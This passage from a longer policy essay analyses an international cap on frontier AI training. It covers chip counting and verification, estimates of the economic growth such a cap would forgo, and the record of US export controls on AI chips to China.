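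Nuclear inspectors have a harder job in one respect than chip inspectors would. The Rokkasho plant, which Japan has been building for decades, would handle about eight tonnes of plutonium a year, much of it dissolved in liquid. If the inspectors' measurements were off by 1%, they could miss 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's figure. As the industry grows, the same percentage error could conceal enough plutonium for more bombs. Chips come in whole units, so a careful count needn't have any such error, though inspectors would have to make sure that chips recorded as scrapped really were.

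The more serious threat to counting chips is that a dangerous run will need fewer of them as algorithms improve. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that 100,000 chips on a run of 10²⁶ FLOP are much easier to notice than 1,000 chips on a run of 10²⁴, and that clusters of 16 chips probably can't be monitored reliably. If a dangerous run needs 10,000 chips today and algorithms improve threefold a year, it will need 100 in a little over four years, or in two years if they improve tenfold a year. Scher and colleagues expect sites that small to be hard to find. Money will matter little by then, because 100 chips cost about $4 million.

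### When growth itself defeats the cap

Let *S* be the world's stock of AI chips, *u* the share that inspectors can't account for, and *C* the number of chips needed to reach the forbidden capability in a year. A hidden programme can succeed only if *u* × *S* ≥ *C*. Suppose the forbidden capability is whatever a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP produces. About 32,000 H100s could do that run in a year, and the world has about 44 million, so to rule out a hidden programme, inspectors can lose track of at most about one chip in 1,400.

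If the stock of chips grows by 30% a year for ten years, inspectors may lose at most one chip in 19,000. If the stock doesn't grow but algorithms improve threefold each year for three years, they may lose at most one in 37,000. Both limits are too strict, since missing chips are dangerous only if somebody gathers them in one place with fast connections, but this doesn't affect the comparison. Three years of ordinary algorithmic progress would strain the inspectors more than ten years of economic growth at ten times today's rate.

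Growth alone therefore defeats a narrow cap only if the stock of chips grows with the economy and inspectors fail to keep up. The stock will grow with the economy if AI does much of the work, but may not if people get richer from housing, tourism or medicine. To keep up, inspectors would have to cut the missing share of chips by about 23% a year at 30% growth and by about 3% a year at 3% growth, which an agency with a growing budget ought to manage.

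A cap must also prevent breakout, in which a government uses chips it legally holds to finish a forbidden run before anyone can stop it. If one government holds enough chips to do this, knowing where every chip is won't prevent it. The authority could limit how many chips any one country holds or how fast they connect to one another, and total output could still rise. But if the ordinary economy came to need enormous connected clusters everywhere, a limit on chips would also limit the economy, like the German steel ceiling.

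Growth could also remove the chokepoints in the chip supply chain. In a world 14 times richer, many more countries could pay for their own chip industry, and they would have more reason to build one if a treaty rationed the chips they could buy. Barnett thinks a way to make advanced chips without today's enormous factories is unlikely in the near term, since new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. But an authority that expects very fast growth, with AI doing the engineering, shouldn't assume the next process will take that long.

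## Estimating the growth that a narrow cap gives up

Growth that fast would need AI that can do most of the work, which a cap on frontier AI forbids. To estimate the loss, suppose an authority stops everyone from training a model stronger than today's best, but lets people buy chips, build data centres and use existing models as they like. Let *U* be world output in a given year without the cap, and *C* world output in that year with the cap. The loss is *U* − *C*, summed over the years.

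Companies would stop some of their investment in AI, which lowers *C* at once. Existing models would keep spreading through the economy, which raises *C*, so the authority shouldn't count those gains as lost. The rest of the loss is any faster growth that only stronger AI could have produced. Economists can already measure the investment, and surveys give some idea of how much existing models could still add. Economists have only theory to go on for the faster growth, because nobody has built the stronger AI yet.

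### Investment that would stop

The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts American spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. This spending adds much less to American GDP, because GDP counts only what a country produces at home. A $40,000 chip from Taiwan adds $40,000 to investment and subtracts $40,000 as an import, leaving GDP unchanged.

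Subtracting imported AI equipment from GDP only removes what the investment figures had added, though journalists often describe these imports as a drag on growth. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* quotes an estimate that they took about 1.5 percentage points off American growth in the third quarter of 2026, when the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3%. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn finds that the addition and the subtraction were about equal in that quarter, so the net contribution was close to nothing.

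The contribution of any kind of spending to growth is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its growth rate. Spending that makes up 2.5% of GDP and grows by 20% a year adds 0.5 percentage points, or about 0.13 if three quarters of it goes on imports. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), by three Federal Reserve economists, applies a more careful version of this calculation to software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtracts net imports of computers and parts. According to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), the result was 0.73 points of the 2.1% growth in the first quarter of 2026, but only 0.14 points in the quarter before. These figures are probably too high, because they include ordinary office software and power lines that have nothing to do with AI.

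Other estimates vary just as much. The title of TechRadar's *'Basically zero'* quotes Jan Hatzius, the chief economist at Goldman Sachs, on how much AI spending added to growth in 2025. In CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*, the research firm Capital Economics puts the effect at about 0.3 percentage points in 2025 and expects the same in 2026. Economists at Wells Fargo attribute about a quarter of the past year's growth to AI spending, even after subtracting imports, according to Marketplace's *Second quarter GDP growth is brought to you* (2026). Much of the disagreement is about which spending counts as AI and how much of it goes abroad.

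A contribution to growth is also the wrong measure for judging a cap. Investment adds to growth only while it is rising, so a constant $840 billion a year would add nothing, yet output would still fall if the spending stopped. Furman estimated that fall with a model of the American economy that the Federal Reserve uses in its forecasts. He counted only spending above its earlier trend, which reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, and assumed that 75% of it went on imports. He estimates that the buildout has raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the extra spending by people whose shares have gone up. If the buildout and that extra spending both ended, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after.

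Capital Economics gets a similar answer. It estimates that a 10% fall in AI spending would take 0.1% off growth, so a complete stop would reduce it by around 1% if the effect scaled proportionally.

One reason for the small loss is that AI has taken money and builders from other projects. Furman reports that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Factory construction fell by 22% over the past year. Some of this investment would recover if data centres stopped competing for loans and construction crews.

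A world authority would have to count the losses in Taiwan and South Korea too, because the imports that Americans subtract from their own output count as output there. The whole $840 billion is about 0.8% of world output. That is a reasonable upper limit on the loss from ending the American buildout, because some of the spending would continue to serve customers of existing models, and most people who lost their jobs would eventually find others.

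### What existing models still have to offer

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the previous two. The share that said yes rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. In the first half of that period, between 20% and 23% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months (Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026), so adoption has been slightly faster than they predicted. At the same pace, AI would take about nine more years to reach every business.

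Longer comparisons are unreliable because the Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, as Willison (2026) notes in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. In October 2026 the Bureau also replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because of an executive order. Just before that change, about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees were using AI.

A firm that uses AI may use it very little. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on a longer Census questionnaire, reports that 57% of adopters used it in three or fewer parts of the business. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. More than two thirds used AI themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten had seen no effect on productivity, but on average the executives expected AI to raise it by 1.4%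 over the next three years, or about half a percentage point a year.

These effects may be small because firms are slow to reorganise around a tool that already works. In that case, most of the gains from existing models are still to come, and the cap doesn't affect them. But if the effects are small because the tool isn't good enough, there may be little left to gain without a better one, and a cap that blocks better tools would give up more growth.

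The evidence from software supports both. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. Programmers still have to decide what to build, test it and find people who want it. Firms might learn to do these things faster with existing models, but some of the work may need judgement that those models lack. Similarly, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion told McKinsey in 2026 that they were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

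The remaining gain is roughly the share of the economy's work that a model can do profitably, multiplied by the cost it saves on that work. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, used this approach in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He estimated that within ten years AI would profitably take over about 4.6% of tasks and save about 14% of their cost, raising productivity by roughly 0.7% in total. But he relied on experiments with models from 2023 or earlier. If today's models could do 20% of tasks and save a quarter of the cost, the gain would be 5%, which is again about half a percentage point a year over ten years.

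Delivering these gains takes chips to run the models. A cap on training doesn't restrict those chips. But the MIRI draft would also let two governments limit how many chips the world makes, and a tight limit would reduce the gains from models that people are already allowed to use.

### How machines that can do all the work would speed up growth

In an ordinary economy, people can add machines much faster than workers. A bakery that keeps buying ovens eventually has more than its bakers can run. Economists say that capital and labour are complements, meaning output depends mostly on whichever is scarcer. Long-run growth in rich countries, at about 2% a year, has therefore come from technology that makes each worker more productive.

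Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed what economic theory predicts if AI removes this limit. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, begin with the extreme case, in which a machine can do anything a worker can:

*Y* = *AK* + *BL*

*Y* is output, *K* is the stock of machines, *L* is the number of workers, and *A* and *B* are how productive each machine and each worker is. Because machines can now build machines, *A* also measures how many copies of itself a machine can make in a year. If people save a share *s* of output and a share *d* of the machines wears out each year, the stock of machines grows at the rate *sA* − *d*. For example, if a machine produces half its own value each year, people save 40% of output, and 5% of machines wear out, the stock grows by 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 15% a year. Output soon grows at nearly the same rate, even without further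 inventions. If *A* also rises, growth accelerates.

Explosive growth therefore depends on machines that can replace workers almost everywhere, including in the factories that make the machines. It also depends on people continuing to save, though Trammell and Korinek show that, under standard assumptions about savers, saving can't fall fast enough to prevent the acceleration.

Natural resources might still hold growth back. Call everything that machines can't reproduce "land". If land's share of income stays fixed, the economy settles at a growth rate of

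*g*Y = *g*A / (1 − α),

where *g*A is the growth rate of technology and α is the share of income that goes to everything except land. Today only physical capital can accumulate freely, and its share is about a third, so output grows about 1.5 times as fast as technology. If machines could do all the work and land took 5%, output would grow 20 times as fast. Technology that improved by 1% a year would then produce growth of 20% a year instead of 1.5%. With a land share of 20%, growth would be only 5%.

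Resources currently earn less than 5% of income, and people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth. Trammell and Korinek therefore doubt that growth is close to a hard limit. But output would stop growing if production required a scarce input that machines couldn't make more of or replace.

Automating research alone is a less reliable route to explosive growth than using machines to do ordinary production work. Automated research speeds up growth if many AI researchers can usefully work in parallel, but it may not if they keep waiting for experiments.

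The output lost to a cap differs from the income workers lose. As machines multiply in these models, workers' share of income falls towards zero. Wages could still rise, because a tiny share of an enormous output can be large, but they could also fall.

Korinek and Donghyun Suh explored the path to that point in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They ranked human tasks by how much computation a machine would need to do each one. As computing gets cheaper, machines can do tasks higher in the ranking. In one scenario there is always harder work left for people, and wages can keep rising. In two others AI can do every task within 20 years or within five, and wages eventually collapse even though output grows much faster. A cap on training would keep machines to roughly the tasks they can do now.

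GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, models a single economy, whereas the RAND model compares two rivals. In GATE, investors decide how quickly automation advances. They buy compute to train systems that automate more tasks, and the extra output pays for more compute. Rapid expansion costs more than gradual expansion, which slows this loop. A cap on training compute would fix the share of tasks that AI can do in the model, so more investment could only produce more of the same kind of AI labour. The growth lost to such a cap depends heavily on how much computation the remaining tasks would take, which nobody knows.

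### The sceptics' case

The economist Matt Clancy and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu debated explosive growth in *The Great Inflection?* (2023). They defined it as growth of about 20% a year, ten times the rate of the past century, for at least ten years. If AI could do most or all of the work that people do, Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65%, and Clancy put it at 10% to 20%.

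Clancy's main argument is that the tasks people still do are a bottleneck, so automation speeds up invention only as much as it frees people to work on those tasks. Suppose an invention needs many separate tasks and nobody can skip any. If machines do half of them instantly, people still need as long as before for the other half. If the people who used to do the automated half can help, the invention takes half the time. He also pointed out that ideas get harder to find. If people automate 1% of tasks a year and each remaining task takes 1% more work each year, growth stays steady, which is roughly what happened in the twentieth century.

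Besiroglu replied that AI could still raise output by one or two orders of magnitude if it did three quarters of all tasks, because AI workers would be so plentiful. A calculation shows that the two men mostly disagree about speed. Suppose AI does a share *s* of all tasks at no cost, and people move to the rest. If output needs every task in fixed proportions, it rises to 1/(1 − *s*) times its old level. If more of one task can partly make up for less of another (an elasticity of substitution of one half), it rises to 1/(1 − *s*)² times its old level.

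| Share of tasks AI does | Highest output, compared with before | Extra growth a year if this takes 10 years | Extra growth a year if this takes 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 to 1.8 times | 3% to 6% | 0.3% to 0.6% |
| 50% | 2 to 4 times | 7% to 15% | 0.7% to 1.4% |
| 75% | 4 to 16 times | 15% to 32% | 1.4% to 2.8% |
| 90% | 10 to 100 times | 26% to 58% | 2.3% to 4.7% |

These are upper limits, since real AI workers need chips, electricity and equipment. But they show that explosive growth requires AI to take over most tasks, though not all, within a decade or two. If that takes a century, growth looks like what people are used to.

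Besiroglu expected the compute needed to automate 90% of tasks to arrive no more than a few decades after the compute for the first 20%, because companies can expand computing power far faster than earlier generations could redesign their factories. If the gap were 30 years, the same formulas would give 7% to 15% extra growth a year, which is very fast but still short of his own definition of explosive. If it were 20 years, they would give 11% to 23%.

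Sceptics also doubt the growth models themselves. One objection in *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) is that if returns to adding machines diminish even slightly, growth stops accelerating and settles at a finite rate. That is correct, but the rate can still be high. In the formula with land, a 5% land share rules out infinite output but allows growth of 20% a year.

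Another objection is that research productivity in the United States has halved about every 13 years, so research effort has to double in that time to maintain the same growth. AI could probably offset this decline for a long time. A thousandfold increase in researchers is about ten doublings, enough for 130 years, provided the new researchers didn't have to wait to use the same laboratories.

The objection about consumers is harder to dismiss. People have only 24 hours a day, and somebody who owns a hundred cars can drive only one at a time. As machine-made goods become cheap, people spend more of their income on what stays scarce, such as a particular teacher's attention or a house by the sea, so measured growth depends more on those things. Owners of machines could keep using them to build more machines, but they would have little reason to do so unless somebody eventually wanted the output.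 The foundation's essay therefore predicts a large but temporary acceleration, and argues that growth is unlikely ever to stay near 30%.

### Tools or general workers

Aguirre's claim that tool AI can provide nearly everything people want is partly a claim about economic growth. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued almost the reverse in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, *Most AI Value Will Come From Broad Automation, Not From R&D*. They thought that formal research explains only a modest part of past productivity growth, and that AI would create most of its value by doing ordinary jobs throughout the economy. They also doubted that AI could automate research much earlier than other work, because a researcher has to handle equipment, work with colleagues and pursue a plan for months, and a system that could do all that could do many other jobs.

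The two later founded Mechanize with Besiroglu. The company aims to automate all work, so they have a financial interest in their conclusion, but global spending figures support it. The world spends about $3 trillion a year on research and development and something like $50 trillion on labor.

The formulas in the previous part support them as well. Each time AI halves the share of tasks left to people, output can rise by the same factor, between two and four. Going from 50% to 75% automation can therefore raise output by the same proportion as going from zero to 50%, and by more in dollars. The most valuable part of automation comes late, and it needs the systems Aguirre wants to discourage or forbid, those that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence.

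Aguirre could still be right about the next few decades. If permitted tools could eventually do half of all tasks, output could rise two to four times without anybody building a forbidden system. Over 30 years, that would add 2 to 5 percentage points to annual growth, at least roughly doubling the present rate. GDP is also a poor measure of what he cares about, because a cheap pill that gave everyone ten more healthy years would add little more to GDP than its price.

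A lot therefore depends on how much work a tool can do before it becomes an agent. Nobody has measured that, and the boundary between tool and agent is hard to maintain. A company that uses a system to answer questions will save money by letting it act on the answers, and its competitors will want to do the same. If many useful jobs need a little autonomy, Aguirre's rules would give up more growth than he expects, or enforcers would have to loosen them.

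### A ten-year example

Suppose the world produces $100 trillion a year and would grow at 3% without AI. Existing models add half a percentage point, so the economy grows at 3.5% under the cap. When companies stop training stronger models, output is 0.8% lower in the first year and 0.4% lower in the second, before people and factories move to other work. That costs about $1.3 trillion. After ten years, the world produces $141 trillion a year under the cap.

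Without the cap, stronger models might add another half a percentage point, for steady growth of 4%. Or they might automate a good part of the economy, raising growth to 8% after the third year. Or they might become able to do nearly all work after the fifth year, raising growth to 30% from then on. The table gives the output lost over the ten years in each case, along with the losses under an acceleration cap that forbids growth above 4% and under a level cap that freezes output at $100 trillion.

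| Growth without any cap | Output in year 10 | Lost under the narrow cap | Lost under the 4% acceleration cap | Lost under the level cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% throughout | $148 trillion | $36 trillion | Nothing | $249 trillion |
| 4%, then 8% after year 3 | $193 trillion | $196 trillion | $160 trillion | $409 trillion |
| 4%, then 30% after year 5 | $452 trillion | $781 trillion | $745 trillion | $994 trillion |

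The world under the narrow cap produces about $1,213 trillion over the ten years. In the first case, the narrow cap costs about 3% of that, a seventh of what the level cap costs. An authority that believed the first case would easily choose the narrow cap.

In the last case the narrow cap gives up nearly as much growth as the acceleration cap, because the AI it forbids is the source of the acceleration. The authority would have limited the growth of the whole economy even though none of its rules were about income. People would still be about 40% richer after ten years, but they would have less than a third of what they could have had. The usual defence of a narrow cap, that it leaves people free to prosper, is much weaker here.

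In the last case, the cap costs about $9.5 trillion, or 1.7% of output, in the first five years, and most of the loss comes later. An authority could therefore see low costs for years and wrongly conclude that the cap was cheap. Lifting it after five years wouldn't avoid the later loss if developers then needed another five years to build what they would already have built without it, because the boom would start five years late. The delay would be more worthwhile if researchers had used the time to learn how to build the systems safely.

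The expected loss depends mostly on how likely the explosive case is. Suppose AI able to do nearly all work would arrive in year five and lead to either the explosive case or steady 4% growth. With a 15% chance of the explosive case, in the middle of Clancy's range, the expected loss is about $150 trillion. With Besiroglu's 65%, it is about $520 trillion, or more than 40% of what the capped world produces. Clancy's figure should be lower still, because he expected any explosion to be near 20% a year rather than 30%.

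These sums are also based on the authority keeping AI frozen. If it left its limit on training unchanged while algorithms improved, legal models would get better, which would reduce the lost output but bring them closer to the systems the cap is meant to prevent. Limiting the supply of chips as well would have the opposite effect. If that eliminated the half point a year that existing models add to growth, it would cost another $33 trillion over the ten years and nearly double the loss in the first case.

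## Judging a real case: chip controls on China

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best AI chips away from China, a very large economy. China can still sell cars and solar panels to most of the world and spend the proceeds on almost anything else. It is in much the same position as Belmor, except that it has its own chip makers and its government had decided years earlier to make the country self-sufficient in chips. The controls restrict only one input, and nobody has tried to stop AI training everywhere, but the results are the best evidence available on whether an outside power can separate a country's wealth from its AI capability.

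### Four years of changing rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, issued the original rules on 7 October 2022. Companies needed a licence to sell China any AI chip above a certain performance, or the equipment to make advanced chips, and BIS would normally refuse one. BIS later said the aim was to restrict China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage".

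The 2022 rules covered a chip only if it was fast and could exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on two of its chips and kept selling them to China, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on one of them. A year later BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the test of connection speed with one of performance per unit of chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall just under the new limits. In December 2024 BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added high-bandwidth memory to the list of controlled items.

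In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration extended the controls to nearly the whole world. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes this "Diffusion Rule". Eighteen allies could buy without limit, while China and 22 other countries under American arms embargoes could expect refusal. Every other country could buy chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so each of these countries could buy about 50,000 of them, enough to complete a training run the size of 2025's largest in about eight months.

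The allocation was close to the kind of per-country chip limit that could lengthen breakout times, but it never took effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Carnegie Endowment (2025) advised the administration to keep some version of the country groups and do more against smuggling. BIS did not replace the rule for 18 months.

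The administration tightened and then loosened the rules for China itself in 2025. In April it required a licence for the H20 (Cleary Trade Watch, *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China*, 2025). In August it let Nvidia and its competitor AMD resume sales in exchange for 15% of the revenue. Trump had first asked for 20%, according to Bauerle Danzman's *A Strategy of Extraction* (2026). Matt Pottinger, who helped design China policy in Trump's first term, had just signed an open letter calling the decision to lift the H20 controls "a strategic misstep" (quoted in Chatham House, *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent*, 2025).

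In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200 in return for a 25% share of the revenue (FDD, *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips*, 2025). The H200 is more than six times as fast as the H20 by TPP. One condition is that shipments of a product to China can't exceed half of what American customers receive (Federal Register, 2026). Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, but the Chinese government indicated it would approve purchases only in exceptional cases (Esposito and Sergi, *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*, 2026). In 2025 it had already told companies to stop buying Nvidia chips (ChinaFile, *Chips and Soybeans*).

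The controls tightened again in November 2026, after leaks about Nvidia's relations with Megaspeed, a Singaporean company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published that December, cites reports that the Commerce Department had paused the investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. If so, *D* was long because officials noticed the problem but chose not to act.

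The new rule deals with rented chips. Chinese companies couldn't buy the best chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the biggest importers of AI chips as sales to China collapsed. The bureau explains that the rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipping chips (BIS, 2026). The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work on the rule and wrote its text.

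According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), companies have needed a licence since 19 November to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a company with a Chinese parent access to more than 12 million TPP. Data centres that share work count as one. The rule also covers chips already installed, if their owner starts renting them to such a customer. Data centres that were already giving such access have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer is American.

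UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers* cites TechCrunch's estimate that 12 million TPP is about 750 H100 or H200 chips. At a realistic speed, 750 H100s would take about 42 years to complete a training run the size of 2025's largest, but only five or six months to complete DeepSeek's final V3 run. The threshold would therefore prevent a Chinese company from renting a frontier training run at one site. The company could still rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites to serve customers or run small experiments, though that setup would be poorly suited to training one large model.

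Other parts of the policy are still changing. BIS eased controls on the United Arab Emirates in July 2026, according to its *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*. By 1 December a licence requirement covered the Emirates again, with an exception for approved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A separate rule from September 2025 would have extended the restrictions on blacklisted firms to their affiliates, but BIS suspended it within two months. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to January 2027.

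### What happened to China's chips, models and economy

The controls seem to have had a large effect on China's computing power. Rhodium Group's figures imply that the compute installed in the United States is about six times all the compute available to Chinese firms. If the United States has roughly three quarters of the world's AI compute, as it did in a count of large AI computers that Epoch AI published in 2025, China would have about an eighth, or some 5.5 million of the world's 44 million H100-equivalents.

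The American economy is only about 1.6 times the size of China's at market exchange rates. If both countries had bought compute in proportion to their output, the gap in compute would also be about 1.6. To produce a sixfold gap by limiting China's wealth alone, an authority would have had to shrink China's economy by nearly three quarters. But export controls can't explain the whole difference, because American companies also chose to spend far more than anyone else. The European Union, most of which faced no controls, had only about 5% of the compute in Epoch AI's count.

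The sixfold gap also didn't keep China below any fixed level of capability. By the earlier arithmetic, about 32,000 H100s could complete in a year a training run the size of 2025's largest, and China has about 170 times that many. The controls can keep China behind the United States, but they came too late to keep it from training models like those of 2025.

Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, hasn't filled the gap. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported a few months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. A 910C has about 80% of an H100's raw speed, so those chips would equal about 480,000 H100s, less than a quarter of what Chinese companies reportedly ordered from Nvidia. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that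 Huawei's output of computing power would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027 because Nvidia is improving faster.

Some of Huawei's output also depends on parts it can't replace. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that TSMC had unknowingly made more than two million chip dies for Huawei, which ordered them through other companies. Huawei also used high-bandwidth memory bought before the December 2024 controls. Chinese memory makers are trying to produce their own, and how much they can make will probably determine how many chips Huawei can produce once those stocks run out.

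The gap between models is much smaller than the gap in chips. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and which now mostly come from China, trail the best closed models by about four months. On cyber tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, puts the lag at four to seven months. Some open-weight models are American, so neither figure strictly compares the two countries. Both probably understate the American lead, because American companies have better unreleased models and because developers can tune a model to do well on known tests.

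The rest of China's economy kept growing. By official figures, output rose by about 5% a year from 2023 to 2025, and the trade surplus reached a record of about $1.2 trillion in 2025. Some private economists think the true growth rate is about half as high, but they mostly blame the collapse of the property market, and any effect of the chip controls would be hard to find in the national accounts. So a narrow control on chips left ordinary growth largely unaffected, as its designers intended. It also left the Chinese government with plenty of money to spend on getting round the control.

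### Why six times fewer chips cost only a few months

Stockpiles, smuggling and rented chips help explain why the compute gap is no larger than six to one, but they can't explain why a sixfold gap produces such a short delay, because Rhodium's figure for China already includes all the compute its firms can get.

No one knows how many chips smugglers bring into China. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated that they brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That would be about 2.5% of China's present stock, though a larger share of its best chips. Rented compute could matter more. If Chinese companies rented all of the data centre in Johor, Malaysia, its 584,000 H100-equivalents would equal about a tenth of China's total.

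Most of the short delay may simply be arithmetic. A developer with fewer chips reaches a given level later, and how much later depends on how fast everybody is improving. If one developer has *G* times as much training compute as another, and the compute behind the best models, adjusted for better algorithms, grows by a factor of *g* each year, the lag in years is

*L* = log *G* / log *g*.

Epoch AI has estimated that frontier training compute grew about fourfold a year. If algorithms improve threefold a year, *g* is 12, so a sixfold gap amounts to a lag of log 6 / log 12, or about 0.72 years, just under nine months. If training compute only doubles each year, *g* is 6 and the lag is one year. On these figures, one would expect China to trail by only nine to twelve months, even without smuggling or copying beyond what they already include.

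The measured lag is shorter than that, at four to seven months. At *g* = 12, a developer with 2.3 to 4.3 times less compute would lag by that much. Chinese developers may be making up the difference by using a larger share of their chips for training, since they have fewer customers to serve. They may also be more efficient, as DeepSeek was when it adapted its methods to the chips it could get.

Copying probably explains a good part of it. American and Chinese researchers read one another's papers, and a developer can also train a model on a competitor's output. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic has a commercial and political interest in the accusation, but the technique is common. In the RAND model's terms, such copying makes λx negative. The November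 rule did nothing to slow copying, and it removed the Diffusion Rule's control on exporting the files that contain closed American models, a control BIS had never enforced.

How well a worldwide cap would hold depends partly on how much of the gap Chinese developers close by copying. If they keep up mainly by copying, they would slow down when the leaders stopped, and a cap that bound everyone would hold better than the record of the chip controls suggests. If they keep up mainly through their own efficiency gains, they would go on improving with the chips they have, and the authority's limit would erode, as Barnett and others worry.

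A government that measures the lag in months can also misjudge its own safety. If AI improves faster, a constant lag of five months means a larger gap in capability. But five months is very little time to build defences, and a government that relied on the lag would have to build them again for every new model.

### Whether the controls delay China or push it to make its own chips

Supporters of the controls argue that their effect grows with time. The chips that Chinese companies bought or smuggled in 2023 fall further behind every year, and Nvidia's newest ones are getting harder to obtain. Companies with less compute can also serve fewer customers, which leaves them less money and experience to put into the next model. The complaint by DeepSeek's founder about the chip ban also supports their case.

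Nvidia has argued for years that controls help Huawei by giving Chinese companies a reason to buy its chips, which brings it the revenue and programmers it needs to compete. Selling to China, in Nvidia's view, would keep the country dependent on American technology. There is some evidence for this. Before the controls, Chinese internet companies much preferred Nvidia's chips, and few programmers wanted to rewrite their software for Huawei's. In 2024 the Chinese government also set up a third national chip fund, worth about $47 billion.

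But Beijing's plan to replace foreign chips dates from before 2022, and Beijing kept to it when Washington relented. It discouraged purchases of the H20 and H200, and according to FDD it will reportedly exclude some of the approved chips from subsidy programmes. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* similarly says that China is investing heavily in its own chips although it depends on American ones, which is why smugglers bring them in.

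Rhodium Group has tried to estimate how much difference the choice makes. In one scenario, the United States sells chips more freely and lets Chinese companies rent compute through American cloud providers. In another, it enforces strict controls on smuggling and renting and stops H200 sales. The outcomes in both scenarios depend on how well China does at making its own chips.

| American policy | Compute gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip making does poorly | Gap in 2030 if it does well |
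|---|---|---|---|
| Freer sales and rentals | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict controls | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

In the most extreme version of Nvidia's claim about substitution, strict controls would guarantee that Chinese chip making does well, and freer sales would guarantee that it does poorly. The table then gives a gap of 5 to 1 in 2030 under either policy. If the effect is any weaker, strict controls leave the United States further ahead than freer sales do. So on Rhodium's numbers, faster substitution could cancel the benefit of the controls by 2030 but couldn't reverse it.

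That result holds only if Rhodium's optimistic case is optimistic enough, and it covers only the period to 2030. If China made all its own chips by then, it would have permanently escaped the chokepoint, and strict controls could have hastened its escape. The delay is worth having if dangerous AI arrives before 2030, but if it arrives in 2040, the controls may have used up the best means of enforcing a later cap. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of the two policies, with Beijing pursuing self-reliance throughout.

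Four years of chip controls are weak evidence about whether a strict cap on chips would work. The controls were partial, because China kept its existing chips, power stations, engineers and data, and no inspector could visit its data centres. BIS could deny China chips, but it had no authority over what anyone trained. The rules also changed so often that companies could stock up before each new one and redesign products after it. American officials wanted to stay ahead in military technology and never aimed for a full halt. Meanwhile, American companies were pushing the frontier forward as fast as they could, which kept raising the level China was trying to reach and increased how much it could learn by copying.

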